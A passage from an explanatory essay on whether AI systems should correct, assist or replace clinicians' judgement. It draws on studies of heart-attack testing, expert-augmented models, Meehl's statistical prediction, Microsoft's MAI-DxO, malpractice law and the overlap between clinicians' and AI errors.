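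The most direct evidence comes from differences between shifts. Some triage teams' patients were more likely to be tested than others', and patients could not choose which team was on duty. On average, arriving during a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to health. But among the highest-risk fifth, the death rate over the following year was about 2.5 percentage points lower on the shifts that tested most than on those that tested least, a reduction of roughly a third. This was not a randomised trial, and high-testing teams may have differed in other ways. But lower-risk patients did not benefit, as they should have if those teams had given better care in general.

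It is much clearer that doctors missed some patients than how many they missed. Depending on the assumptions, the estimate ranges from 16% to almost 100% of the number they tested. An analysis of 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients also found both over-testing and under-testing, although insurance claims contain too little detail to rule out every reason doctors might have had for their decisions.

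### What the doctors weighed wrongly

To understand these mistakes, Mullainathan and Obermeyer built simpler and more complex versions of part of their model. The version that best predicted whom doctors would test used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted who had a blockage used 224. Doctors gave roughly the right weight to most of the 49, but too little to many other variables whose small effects add up.

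Doctors also gave some facts too much weight. At the same predicted risk, they were 16 percentage points more likely to test patients who came in with chest pain than other patients. They relied too heavily on symptoms in general, and somewhat too heavily on age and other demographic facts, while neglecting past laboratory results and vital signs. Software can easily combine hundreds of old measurements, so a predictive system could plausibly make up for this weakness.

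Telling doctors to test less would not solve the problem. On the shifts with the least testing, doctors ordered fewer wasteful tests, but they also tested only 5.8% of the highest-risk patients, compared with 32.3% on the shifts with the most testing. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that ideal testing would mean 47% fewer tests, and that 29% of the tests worth doing would go to patients whom doctors currently don't test. Achieving this requires some way to identify which individual patients should be tested.

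### Asking clinicians to estimate the risk

Doctors' decisions reveal their estimates of risk only indirectly, because the decisions also depend on cost and the patient's wishes. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) collected doctors' estimates directly. They began with 24,508 intensive care cases and 17 variables, which an algorithm reduced to 126 simple rules, each describing a group of patients. A rule might describe people over 75 with low blood pressure and a low score for consciousness.

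Fifteen clinicians, who were not shown the actual death rates, then judged on a five-point scale whether patients in each group were more or less likely to die than the average patient. The researchers ranked the groups by the clinicians' estimates and again by actual death rate, and examined the groups whose two ranks differed most.

The clinicians were right about most groups, but they overestimated the danger of being over 80 for patients in otherwise reasonable condition. They also underestimated the danger of high blood levels of urea and bilirubin, which can indicate kidney and liver trouble. A developer who wanted to make up for clinicians' mistakes might start with these.

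But some of the largest gaps came from faults in the data. Patients with breathing tubes cannot be properly assessed for consciousness, so the database gave them the lowest possible score. The clinicians took that score to mean a deep coma and rated the risk as high. Among patients with low scores, 28% of those without a tube had died, compared with 19% of those with one.

The clinicians' expectations also differed from the data on blood oxygen. The measurement was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled in the average. Patients with good oxygen levels died more often than the clinicians expected. The clinicians were right about those without a breathing tube, of whom 4.6% died. The overall death rate was higher because most patients with a real measurement in that range had a tube, and 13% of those with a tube died.

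A developer who treated every disagreement between clinicians and the data as a clinician's mistake would have overridden sound judgements. Gennatas and colleagues instead gave less weight to the rules that clinicians disputed. This improved predictions after the database had been recoded and for patients treated in later years, though not for patients from the original data. Keeping only the 53 rules on which clinicians and the data agreed most made predictions worse, so some of the disputed rules were probably useful.

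In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) used the method to predict when children could come off a ventilator. They asked 25 clinicians about 46 rules. At a second hospital, the AUC rose from 0.791 to 0.799, a gain they consider unlikely to matter in practice.

Their largest disagreement, over children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours, shows how hard it can be to say who is wrong. The clinicians thought these children had an unusually good chance of coming off it within the next 12 hours, but none of those in the training data had done so. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the clinicians misunderstood the question and assumed the children were already considered ready. Yet at the second hospital, 40% of such children came off successfully. The researchers also warn that experts may share a bias, in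 which case their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

### When nobody learns the outcome

Heart attacks have consequences that show up later, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer could check on patients whom doctors had not tested. Some clinical decisions make such a check impossible. Many patients remain in a coma after a cardiac arrest. If doctors expect one of them not to recover and withdraw life support, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether the doctors were right.

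Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 such patients in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. For 1,429 of them, the outcome under continued treatment was unknown, mostly because of a decision to limit treatment or because another fatal complication came first. A model trained to treat all these deaths as proof that recovery was impossible would largely learn to predict when doctors give up. The researchers instead used three to five experts' estimates of the chance that each patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive.

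Models that ranked patients with known outcomes about equally well could still give very different probabilities for patients whose outcomes were unknown. Bringing the researchers' own model closer to the experts' estimates generally made it less accurate for patients with known outcomes. The estimates are useful, but they cannot reveal a mistake that all the experts share. If doctors are too pessimistic about some group of coma patients, a system trained to match the experts' estimates may underestimate those patients' chances too. This seriously limits the argument, because clinicians may prevent anyone from seeing the outcomes of the patients they misjudge most badly.

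### Helping clinicians reason

Sokol and colleagues agree that AI should make up for clinicians' weaknesses but object to systems that deliver a ready-made answer. They argue that developers have pursued superhuman scores on narrow benchmarks and produced few tools that doctors use. Their main example is sepsis in children. Two children may have identical measurements at noon even though one is recovering and the other is getting worse. A system that uses only the noon measurements will make the same prediction for both.

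Sokol and colleagues attribute most diagnostic errors to poor judgement under pressure and uncertainty, and fewer to lack of knowledge. Doctors hold on to a first impression, or settle on a diagnosis before considering all the evidence. A system trained to imitate their decisions may learn the same habits. Sokol and colleagues would prefer tools that leave the decision to the doctor but point out evidence against the current diagnosis, remind the doctor how common a disease is, or show how a patient's condition might change under different treatments.

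The paper proposes this approach but does not test a tool built on it. The approach also seems to fit some errors better than others. A doctor choosing between two diagnoses could use help comparing them. But many of the high-risk patients in the heart-attack study never had an ECG, apparently because no doctor suspected a heart problem. A tool that works only when the doctor asks about the heart would not have helped them, whereas a risk prediction can alert the doctor to the possibility.

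### Hard for clinicians, or hard for everyone?

Clinicians may do badly with certain patients because the outcome depends on chance or on facts nobody has. If this were true of the 200 difficult patients in the earlier example, a system built for them would do no better on them and would still do worse on the other 800.

*Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) compared COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts, with the pooled guesses of online workers about whether 1,000 defendants would reoffend. In about 32% of cases, one was right and the other wrong, so always following the right one would have raised accuracy from around 65% to 81%. But the researchers found almost no way to tell which to follow. In the disputed cases, their best combined model had an AUC of 0.60, barely better than the 0.59 they got without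 COMPAS. The 19% of defendants whom both misjudged looked much like the other defendants.

The online workers were not experts and saw only a few facts about each defendant, so the result may not carry over to medicine. Still, it means that clinicians' high error rate for a group does not by itself justify building a system for that group. Developers also need to show, on patients not used in training, that the available data can predict what clinicians miss. The heart-attack model met this requirement, since patients it rated as high-risk had serious events far more often, even when their doctors had seen no reason to test them.

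### What clinicians know that the record does not contain

A system might also override clinicians when they are right. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way to check whether doctors use information that an algorithm lacks. The paper applies this method to emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut, for whom doctors can use a risk score based on nine facts.

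The researchers paired patients who matched exactly or almost exactly on those nine facts, then repeatedly swapped the doctors' decisions at random within the pairs. If doctors knew nothing useful beyond the nine facts, the swapped decisions should have fitted the patients' outcomes about as well as the real ones. The real decisions fitted better, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors overall. This can happen because a doctor may weigh the recorded facts poorly but still notice something important that nobody recorded.

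It is harder to tell which patients a doctor's opinion is worth having for. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) divided 2,893 of these bleeding patients into groups with identical values and got 669 groups, most of them too small to analyse. They then grouped patients whom a chosen family of simple models could not usefully tell apart, which produced seven groups. A hospital could check in which of these seven groups doctors' decisions still predict outcomes, and ask for doctors' opinions on those patients.

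Some unrecorded knowledge can be written down. Sokol and colleagues describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who recognised dangerous infections before the blood results arrived but could not explain how. Researchers went through individual cases with them and identified the signs they were using, some of them the opposite of those in adults. Hospitals could then teach these signs to other staff. Until such knowledge is recorded, a system that has only the patient's record should prompt clinicians to look again and leave them free to disagree.

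### If the system ends up working alone

A system built to be weak on easy cases is dangerous if no clinician handles them. In the earlier example, the specialised system made 140 mistakes on its own, compared with the clinicians' 96. A hospital might still use it alone at night or during a staff shortage, or clinicians might stop checking its answers. The training method that Wilder and colleagues propose could create this weakness, because cases likely to be passed to a human have little influence on what the model learns.

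Developers can reduce the risk by testing the system alone on routine patients and requiring a minimum level of accuracy there, even if this lowers accuracy somewhat on difficult ones. They can also label the system for use only with a clinician, though a busy hospital may not comply. They may need to rebuild the system if clinicians improve, or if it moves to a hospital where clinicians make different mistakes.

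AI can also help misjudged patients without becoming less accurate for anyone else. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained their model to predict risk as accurately as possible across all patients, and only afterwards looked for doctors' mistakes. A hospital could train a model the same way and show a warning only when a patient at high predicted risk is about to go untested. In their data, a warning limited to the two highest-risk groups would have applied to about one in 110 untested patients. Of the patients it would have flagged, roughly one in 12 had a serious cardiac event or died within 30 days.

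## The case for letting the more accurate party decide alone

A doctor can ignore a warning about an untested patient, which is a problem according to the third position. If a system is clearly more accurate than clinicians at some decision, a clinician who can overrule it will probably overrule more right answers than wrong ones, so patients would do better if the system's answer were final. The same reasoning would leave the decision to clinicians wherever they are more accurate.

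### Meehl's broken leg

The argument is much older than medical AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' judgement with formulas as ways to make predictions from facts about a person. He reviewed about 20 studies of outcomes such as success in training, parole violations and recovery from psychosis. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Clinicians were substantially more accurate in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

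Meehl accepted that a formula should sometimes be overruled. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would set the prediction aside, because the formula has no variable for broken legs, which are too rare to have mattered in the data used to build it.

A broken leg is an unusually good reason to overrule a formula, because anyone can check it and someone in a cast will almost certainly stay at home. Clinicians' reasons are seldom this solid. They may be an impression that a patient looks well, or a theory about why this case is different. Almost every patient has something unusual about them, so a clinician who wants a reason to disagree can usually find one. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians left to themselves identify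 too many exceptions, and that their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. They thought clinicians might beat the formula if they overruled it less often, but nobody had tested this properly.

Clinicians can also lower accuracy by overruling the system, even if they are better than chance at spotting its errors. Suppose a system gives the right yes-or-no answer for 900 of 1,000 patients. Overruling it improves accuracy only if the system is more likely to be wrong than right about that patient, and on average it is wrong about one patient in ten. A clinician who overrules 60 answers would be right about six of them by chance. If the clinician is right about 20, the total still falls to 880, because 20 errors are corrected and 40 are added. A more selective clinician who overrules ten answers and is right about nine raises the total to 908. If the system is right about 990 patients,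 a clinician can correct at most ten errors.

Clinicians can have useful information and still make the results worse. The doctors who treated stomach bleeding had information that the risk score lacked, but that alone does not justify letting them overrule it. In some trials, AI working alone has scored higher than doctors who could consult it.

### A system that asks its own questions

Meehl's formula relied on a person to notice the broken leg. A system that could gather such information itself would need a clinician less. Most medical AI models receive all the symptoms and test results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) starts with very little information and selects what to gather next. Microsoft's researchers described an early version in *Sequential Diagnosis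 with Language Models* (2025) and published newer results in *Science* in October 2026.

MAI-DxO has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the three most likely diagnoses, and another picks the tests that would best distinguish them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth questions expensive tests that would add little, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. After each discussion, the panel asks more questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

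To test MAI-DxO, the researchers turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The journal publishes these cases for teaching and chooses them partly for their difficulty. MAI-DxO first gets a short summary. A second language model, called the gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases a finding only on specific request. If MAI-DxO orders a test that the file does not mention, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result. An automated judge then compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

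DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, describes a patient who had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working without the panel, focused on nerve damage and missed the cause. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit. It proposed scurvy and confirmed the diagnosis with a vitamin C test. The diet and the bypass were much like Meehl's broken leg, and the system found them without a clinician pointing them out.

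MAI-DxO reached the published diagnosis in 83% of the 304 cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 22% from memory and 36% when they could use textbooks and online references. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

Most of this accuracy comes from the underlying model, GPT-5, which scored 78.9% on the difficult cases alone. The panel raised that to 83.2% and cut the estimated cost of visits and tests from $8,409 to $5,430 per case. Physicians with references spent less, at $4,725, but DoNews also reports that a version with a budget scored 80.9% for $2,241, so the system did not need to order more tests to beat them.

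### What the simulation leaves out

The physicians were generalists working alone on cases that would normally go to specialists or a team. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, criticised the early version of the study because it barred physicians from using textbooks or consulting colleagues, and because 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions. Those physicians spent about 12 minutes on each case and averaged 20%, and the best scored 41%. The newer study addresses part of the criticism. Access to references raised physicians' accuracy by 14 percentage points but still left them 47 points behind. Nobody knows how much of that gap a team of specialists would close. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* itself calls it unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master such a range of cases.

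The result is harder to apply to ordinary patients. None of the people in the journal's cases were healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the researchers could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that the patient did not have. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 patients at a clinic had a disease as puzzling as those in the journal. At the accuracies in the study, the system would correctly diagnose about five more of them than the physicians would. If it also wrongly suspected a rare disease in 5% of the other 990, about 50 people would face unnecessary tests. The 5% is invented, but a hospital would need to know the real figure before letting the system decide alone. The emergency cases are closer to everyday medicine, and the system's lead in them was smaller, at 33 points.

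The system also gets unusually clean information in the simulation. The gatekeeper answers from a written file, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or misunderstand a question. A doctor in the room might also notice, without asking, that the patient is pale and sweating. Language models can also have trouble with open-ended cases. According to M3 Global Research's summary of a 2026 paper in *JAMA Network Open*, Rao and colleagues found that the models settled on a diagnosis too early when several were possible, and judged them unready to make clinical decisions on their own. MAI-DxO's third doctor is meant to prevent this mistake, and the researchers saw MAI-DxO change course in cases where the plain model had stuck with its first impression.

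The study does not show whether patients would be healthier if MAI-DxO made the decisions. Microsoft plans another study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will use the system while receiving their normal care. Researchers will compare its advice with the doctors' assessments. This should show how the system performs with real patients, but doctors will still make the decisions.

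### How the law could push doctors out

If a system proves more accurate for ordinary patients, hospitals may have little choice about using it. Under malpractice law, patients can claim compensation when their care falls below the accepted standard and harms them. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) argues that US law will eventually make clearly superior diagnostic systems part of that standard. A hospital that relied on its doctors instead could then lose a negligence claim if they misdiagnosed a patient.

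Froomkin and colleagues expect that a doctor and a machine may at first do better together than either would alone, because they may make very different kinds of mistakes. As the machine improves, the doctor has fewer of its errors to catch but can still overrule it when it is right. Overruling it also becomes legally dangerous. If the patient is harmed, their lawyer can point out that the machine had the better record, even if the doctor had good reason to think this case was an exception. A doctor who worries about lawsuits would find it safer to agree with the machine. Even without the legal risk, cost could leave the decision to the machine, since a hospital saves money if it no longer pays for both.

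Someone persuaded by Meehl might welcome this outcome, but Froomkin and colleagues think it could eventually make care worse, even if the machine is better when it takes over. Hospitals would need fewer doctors in the specialty and train fewer. But developers would still need expert doctors to produce much of the data for future systems, especially when new diagnostic equipment arrives.

Medical records would also fill up with the machine's own diagnoses. If it regularly mistook one disease for another and doctors treated patients accordingly, the records would contain few correct diagnoses of the disease it missed for a new version to learn from, and perhaps nobody would notice the error. Froomkin and colleagues call this reliance on a single mechanised approach a "diagnostic monoculture". They expect the problem to get worse if machines also choose the treatment, because patients with the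 same symptoms would all receive the same care, with no other treatment to compare it with.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer found under-testing in the heart-attack study partly by comparing triage teams that tested at different rates. If one system had made every decision by the same rule, those differences would not have existed.

Froomkin and colleagues want the law to require meaningful participation by a doctor. They accept that this would be expensive, and that society's interest in keeping human judgement involved conflicts with an individual patient's interest in the best chance of a correct diagnosis. If doctors overrule the machine too often, some patients will be worse off so that the system as a whole can stay reliable.

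### Which patients lose

Even a large improvement in average accuracy can leave some patients worse off. Suppose clinicians diagnose 900 of 1,000 patients correctly and a system diagnoses 950 correctly. If the system's 50 errors are all among the clinicians' 100, replacing the clinicians helps 50 patients and harms nobody. If the clinicians would have diagnosed those 50 patients correctly, the change helps 100 patients and harms 50. The net gain is the same, but in the second case some of the patients harmed might have had an obvious and dangerous illness. MAI-DxO missed about 50 of the 304 journal cases, and its overall score does not show whether physicians solved any of them.

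Defenders can reply that clinicians also misjudge patients, and that choosing the less accurate party harms more people. Dawes, Faust and Meehl rejected the idea that averages are irrelevant to a single case. Someone forced to play Russian roulette once would still choose a gun with one bullet over one with five. This is a good answer if nobody can tell in advance whom the system will misjudge. But if the system does badly with a group that staff can recognise, such as patients with abnormal bones in the hip-fracture audit, the clinician may be more accurate for that group. Following the more accurate party would then mean dividing the work between the clinician and the system.

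The accuracy figures also give every error the same weight, however much harm it does. A doctor who adds an unnecessary scan usually does less damage than one who cancels a necessary one. A hospital could therefore let doctors order further tests against the system's advice but not skip the tests it recommends. The hospital could also list in advance the facts that justify overruling the system, and track how often doctors who overrule it turn out to be right.

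A fault in a widely used system can affect every similar patient, and a second opinion from the same software doesn't help. The software may still make fewer mistakes in total than doctors, whose errors are scattered and harder to trace. Defenders can also point out that retraining thousands of doctors takes years, while developers can correct a software fault everywhere at once, although someone has to find it first.

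Someone also has to notice if the system gets worse. Its accuracy may fall when a hospital buys a new scanner, starts treating different patients, or even upgrades the system. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the *Science* study, gives results for GPT-5.5, a newer model from April 2026. With a simple prompt, it scored 72% on the difficult cases, about seven points below GPT-5. As part of MAI-DxO, it scored almost 87%, better than GPT-5 did in the same role. A hospital could not have predicted from the version number whether its own system would improve.

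A hospital can check a system's accuracy without giving doctors the power to overrule it. It could ask doctors to diagnose a random sample of patients without seeing the system's answers, then compare both sets of diagnoses with what later tests showed. This would keep some doctors practiced at diagnosis and produce records that did not come from the system. However, it would take a lot of work. If the system's accuracy fell from 95% to 93%, the hospital would have to check roughly 1,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

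## Do clinicians and AI make different mistakes?

A second opinion helps only if it is right about some patients the first is wrong about. People who want to build AI for the patients clinicians misjudge therefore assume that AI and clinicians make different mistakes. So do people who worry that AI will fail in ways clinicians would not.

### Measuring shared mistakes

An accurate clinician and an accurate AI system will agree most of the time, even if they work in completely different ways. In the earlier example, each was 90% accurate and their errors were independent, but they were still both right or both wrong on 82% of patients. If each were 99% accurate, that figure would rise to 98%.

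Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, which removes this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means both parties are right about a case or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the agreement expected by chance is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same cases, and a κ of 0 means their errors overlap as much as chance predicts. Error consistency therefore measures whether the two are wrong on the same cases, while the kappa in the comparison of prostate MRI readings measured whether the software and the radiologists gave similar answers.

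Negative values mean that the errors overlap less than chance predicts, but κ cannot fall far below 0 when both parties are accurate. If the clinician and the system in that example share no errors, κ is only −0.11. The value can also be small when errors overlap much more than chance predicts. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where clinicians are wrong about 9.5% of cases, a language model about 7.5%, and both about 1.5%. Independent errors would coincide in 0.71% of cases, so shared errors are about twice as common as chance predicts, yet κ is just 0.10.

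Geirhos and colleagues first used the measure on everyday pictures. In one test, ten people and a set of image-recognition networks named objects whose surfaces had been replaced with the texture of something else, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The average κ was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between a person and a widely used network. That network had a κ of 0.71 with another network of quite different design, so its mistakes matched the other network's much more closely than they matched people's.

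That gap has narrowed. *LAION-C* (2025) found values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and newer vision models. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which tested how models group visual elements, the strongest models scored 0.54 to 0.59 when compared with a panel of ten people, while pairs of people averaged 0.49. The tests differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, and none involved medical images. But these results are a reason not to assume that a 2020 finding about machine errors still holds.

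### A study with no shared misses

Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues (2025), in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, seem to have found a case where the mistakes differ completely. They compared three commercial AI products with radiologists at 67 Moscow hospitals on 3,409 CT scans, of which 1,101 showed bleeding in or around the brain. Radiologists missed 12 of the haemorrhages and AI missed 45, but no haemorrhage was missed by both. Khoruzhaya and colleagues call this "complete complementarity".

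Finding no shared misses is also the most likely result if radiologists and AI make errors independently. The expected number of shared misses would then be 12 × 45 / 1,101, or about 0.5, and there would be none about 60% of the time. With only 12 misses by radiologists, the study cannot rule out substantial overlap either. Its 95% confidence interval allows for AI to miss up to 26.5% of the haemorrhages that radiologists miss, more than six times the 4.1% that AI missed overall.

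The false alarms did not overlap either. Across all 3,409 scans, the published counts give an error consistency of about −0.01, so the mistakes were roughly independent. The study's reported kappa of 0.776 instead measures agreement between the two sets of answers, which was high mainly because both were usually right.

The AI also raised far more false alarms than radiologists, flagging 12.65% of the scans without bleeding, compared with their 0.17%. On 305 scans, only the AI reported a haemorrhage, and it was right about 12 of them. A hospital would have had to recheck about 25 scans to catch each of those 12.

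The way the researchers decided which scans showed bleeding could have hidden haemorrhages that both the radiologists and the AI missed. Two experts made the decision, and they could see the radiologists' reports and the AI's results. If the radiologists and the AI had both called a scan clear, the experts had no prompt to look harder, so these shared misses were the most likely to go unrecorded.

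The radiologists could also see the AI's results. If they had always acted on them, they would have missed only haemorrhages that the AI also missed. Instead, they missed 12 haemorrhages, all of which the AI had flagged, and Khoruzhaya and colleagues do not know why. Because the radiologists had access to the AI's results, the study provides little evidence about the mistakes they make without AI.

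Even here, the AI and the radiologists tended to miss similar kinds of bleeding. Three quarters of the bleeds the AI missed were subarachnoid haemorrhages, which spread over the brain's surface. Radiologists also missed this type most often (four of their 12 misses), and most of the bleeds they missed were small.

### Cancers that both miss

A biopsy is a better test because it does not depend on what anyone saw in the image. In *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 454 women who had been treated for cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other. They compared commercial software's results on the women's mammograms with the radiologists' original reports. The table shows the results, with the numbers expected if the errors were independent in brackets.

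| | Radiologists found the cancer | Radiologists missed it |
|---|---|---|
| AI found the cancer | 205 (145) | 66 (126) |
| AI missed it | 38 (98) | 145 (85) |

The AI and the radiologists missed 145 of the same cancers, 60 more than chance predicts, and their error consistency is about 0.54. The AI found 84% of the cancers that the radiologists found, but only 31% (66 cancers) of those they missed. Together they found 68% of the cancers, compared with 60% for the AI alone and 54% for the radiologists alone. If their errors had been independent, they would have found 81% together.

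Some of these cancers may have been impossible to see on the mammograms. When doctors had found a cancer by ultrasound or MRI because it did not show up on a mammogram, Jung and colleagues used the most recent mammogram from the previous year. AI and radiologists may both miss such cancers because the image lacks the information needed to detect them, which a second reader of the same image cannot supply. Shared misses of this kind therefore do not mean that AI and radiologists examine images in the same way.

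Radiologists and AI may also miss some of the same visible tumours. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) tested AI on cancers that two radiologists had both missed. Amoei and colleagues cite it as evidence that tumours hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI.

Clinicians and AI show some signs of different weaknesses within the remaining cases. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had five radiologists and an AI read mammograms that included 95 cancers. Fifteen of the cancers were missed by at least one radiologist, including six lobular cancers, which often form no distinct lump. The AI missed eight, mostly visible masses, and these were smaller on average (10 mm compared with 16 mm). Jung and colleagues also found more lobular cancers among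 those that only AI detected, though the difference could be due to chance.

These studies can make AI look more complementary to clinicians than it is if they don't check where the AI marked the finding. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 cancers that came to light after a negative screening. The AI had marked the right place in 16 cases and the wrong place in another 11. A study that checked only whether the AI had flagged the patient could count all 27 as detected. Jung and colleagues avoided this by requiring the software to mark the site of the tumour.

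How readily a system calls a case positive also affects how many misses it shares with clinicians. In *Clinical Performance Tradeoffs of ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) Compared with Radiologist Interpretation*, OpenAI's model missed three of 61 cancers and radiologists missed 11. But the model also flagged 35 of the 39 cases without cancer, twice as many as the radiologists did. A program that flagged every mammogram would share no misses with radiologists but would be useless, so comparing misses means little without also comparing false alarms.

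### Physicians and language models

A scan for bleeding has only two possible answers, but a diagnosis based on a patient's symptoms can be wrong in thousands of ways. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors submit cases for others to solve. The physicians gave 40,762 answers, each listing one or more diagnoses in order of likelihood. Five models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, received the same information and each listed five diagnoses per case.

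The researchers then matched different names for the same disease using a standard medical vocabulary and pooled the lists. A diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. They multiplied each source's points by a weight based on its accuracy on a separate fifth of the cases. All physicians shared one weight, because many had diagnosed only a few cases. If a physician lists pneumonia and then a blood clot in the lung, and an equally weighted model lists the clot and then heart failure, the clot ranks first with 1.5 points.

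Combining one physician's list of possible diagnoses with one model's was more accurate than using either list alone, even though four of the five models were better than the average physician. Zöller and colleagues attribute the improvement to physicians and models making different errors. The models failed to list the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and individual physicians listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases.

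These figures show that physicians can make up for some of a model's mistakes, but that their mistakes also overlap considerably with the model's. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases. If their errors had been independent of the models', they would also have listed it in about 51% of the cases a model missed. The published percentages imply an error consistency of about 0.3 for both the model that missed the fewest diagnoses and the one that missed the most.

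Pooling works despite this overlap partly because a physician and a model can get the same case wrong in different ways. When both were wrong, they seldom ranked the same wrong diagnosis first, though two models did so more often. Wrong answers from physicians and models therefore tend to differ, while right answers add up. This doesn't help with a yes-or-no question, which has only one possible wrong answer.

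The gain would probably be smaller in a clinic. The platform's editors may have preferred instructive cases to common, straightforward ones, and Zöller and colleagues consider their result an upper bound. Physicians could also stop after one diagnosis, whereas the models had to give five, so physicians may have considered some of the diagnoses they were counted as missing but not written them down.

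A study of newer models suggests that clinicians and AI both still get the hardest cases wrong. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) gave 150 invented primary-care cases to eight physicians and five AI systems: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3 and Doctorina, a medical product built on language models. Doctorina's first diagnosis was correct in 82% of cases and the physicians' in 57%.

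All five AI systems were wrong about eight cases, and in seven of those, every physician who saw the case was wrong too. Physicians were wrong 43% of the time overall, so chance alone would produce this overlap in at most three or four of the eight. But eight cases is a small sample, and the official answer to a case that nobody solves may be debatable. Most of the study's authors work for the company behind Doctorina, though that gives them no obvious reason to exaggerate the overlap.

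The AI systems made many of the same errors. All five failed together on eight cases in 150, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened in about one case in 1,000. A hospital that buys a second model to check the first should therefore expect less protection than each model's accuracy suggests.

Doctorina did not consistently fail on the same cases when the researchers ran it twice. The error consistency between the two runs was 0.52, or 0.57 counting only cases where both runs produced a valid answer. Some of the difference between a physician's errors and a language model's may therefore be random variation between runs of the model. This variation can still help a pooled answer, but nobody can plan around it, because the model may get different patients wrong each time.

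### What radiologists and networks look at

If a clinician and a system use different information, their errors are more likely to differ persistently. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) blurred mammograms to investigate whether radiologists and neural networks use different information. If removing fine detail changes a reader's answers, the reader must have been using that detail. Ten radiologists and a set of neural networks assessed the same 720 examinations. Each radiologist saw each examination once, at one of nine levels of blur, while the networks processed every level.

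The effect of blurring depended on the type of abnormality. Blurring made microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be a sign of cancer, harder to judge for both radiologists and networks. Radiologists got worse under mild blur and then levelled off, while mild blur had little effect on the networks, which got worse as it increased. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, blurring barely affected the radiologists but made the networks less accurate, because the networks had relied on fine detail that the radiologists did not need.

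The researchers also asked seven radiologists to mark the most suspicious parts of 120 examinations. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside the marked areas harmed the networks about as much as blurring the whole image. Much of what the networks used was therefore in places the radiologists considered unimportant.

Makino and colleagues suspect that the networks depended on the edges of a mass and radiologists on its bright interior. If so, the networks would do worse in women with dense breasts, where surrounding tissue often hides the edges, and radiologists could help with those patients. However, the networks largely stopped depending on fine detail in soft tissue lesions once the researchers trained them on blurred images. The difference came from their training, and a later version might not have it.

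Combining the two types of abnormality made the radiologists and networks look similar, so a study that reports one overall figure can miss a real difference. The evidence on soft tissue lesions includes only 30 malignant cases. It also concerns the information that radiologists and networks use rather than the mistakes they make. Two readers who look for different features can both miss a tumour if all its features are faint.

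Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for the difference in the answers themselves. They use the approach applied earlier to patients with stomach bleeding, of grouping patients whom a chosen set of models cannot tell apart. Formally, within such a group S, the covariance between any model's prediction f(X) and the outcome Y is close to zero:

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

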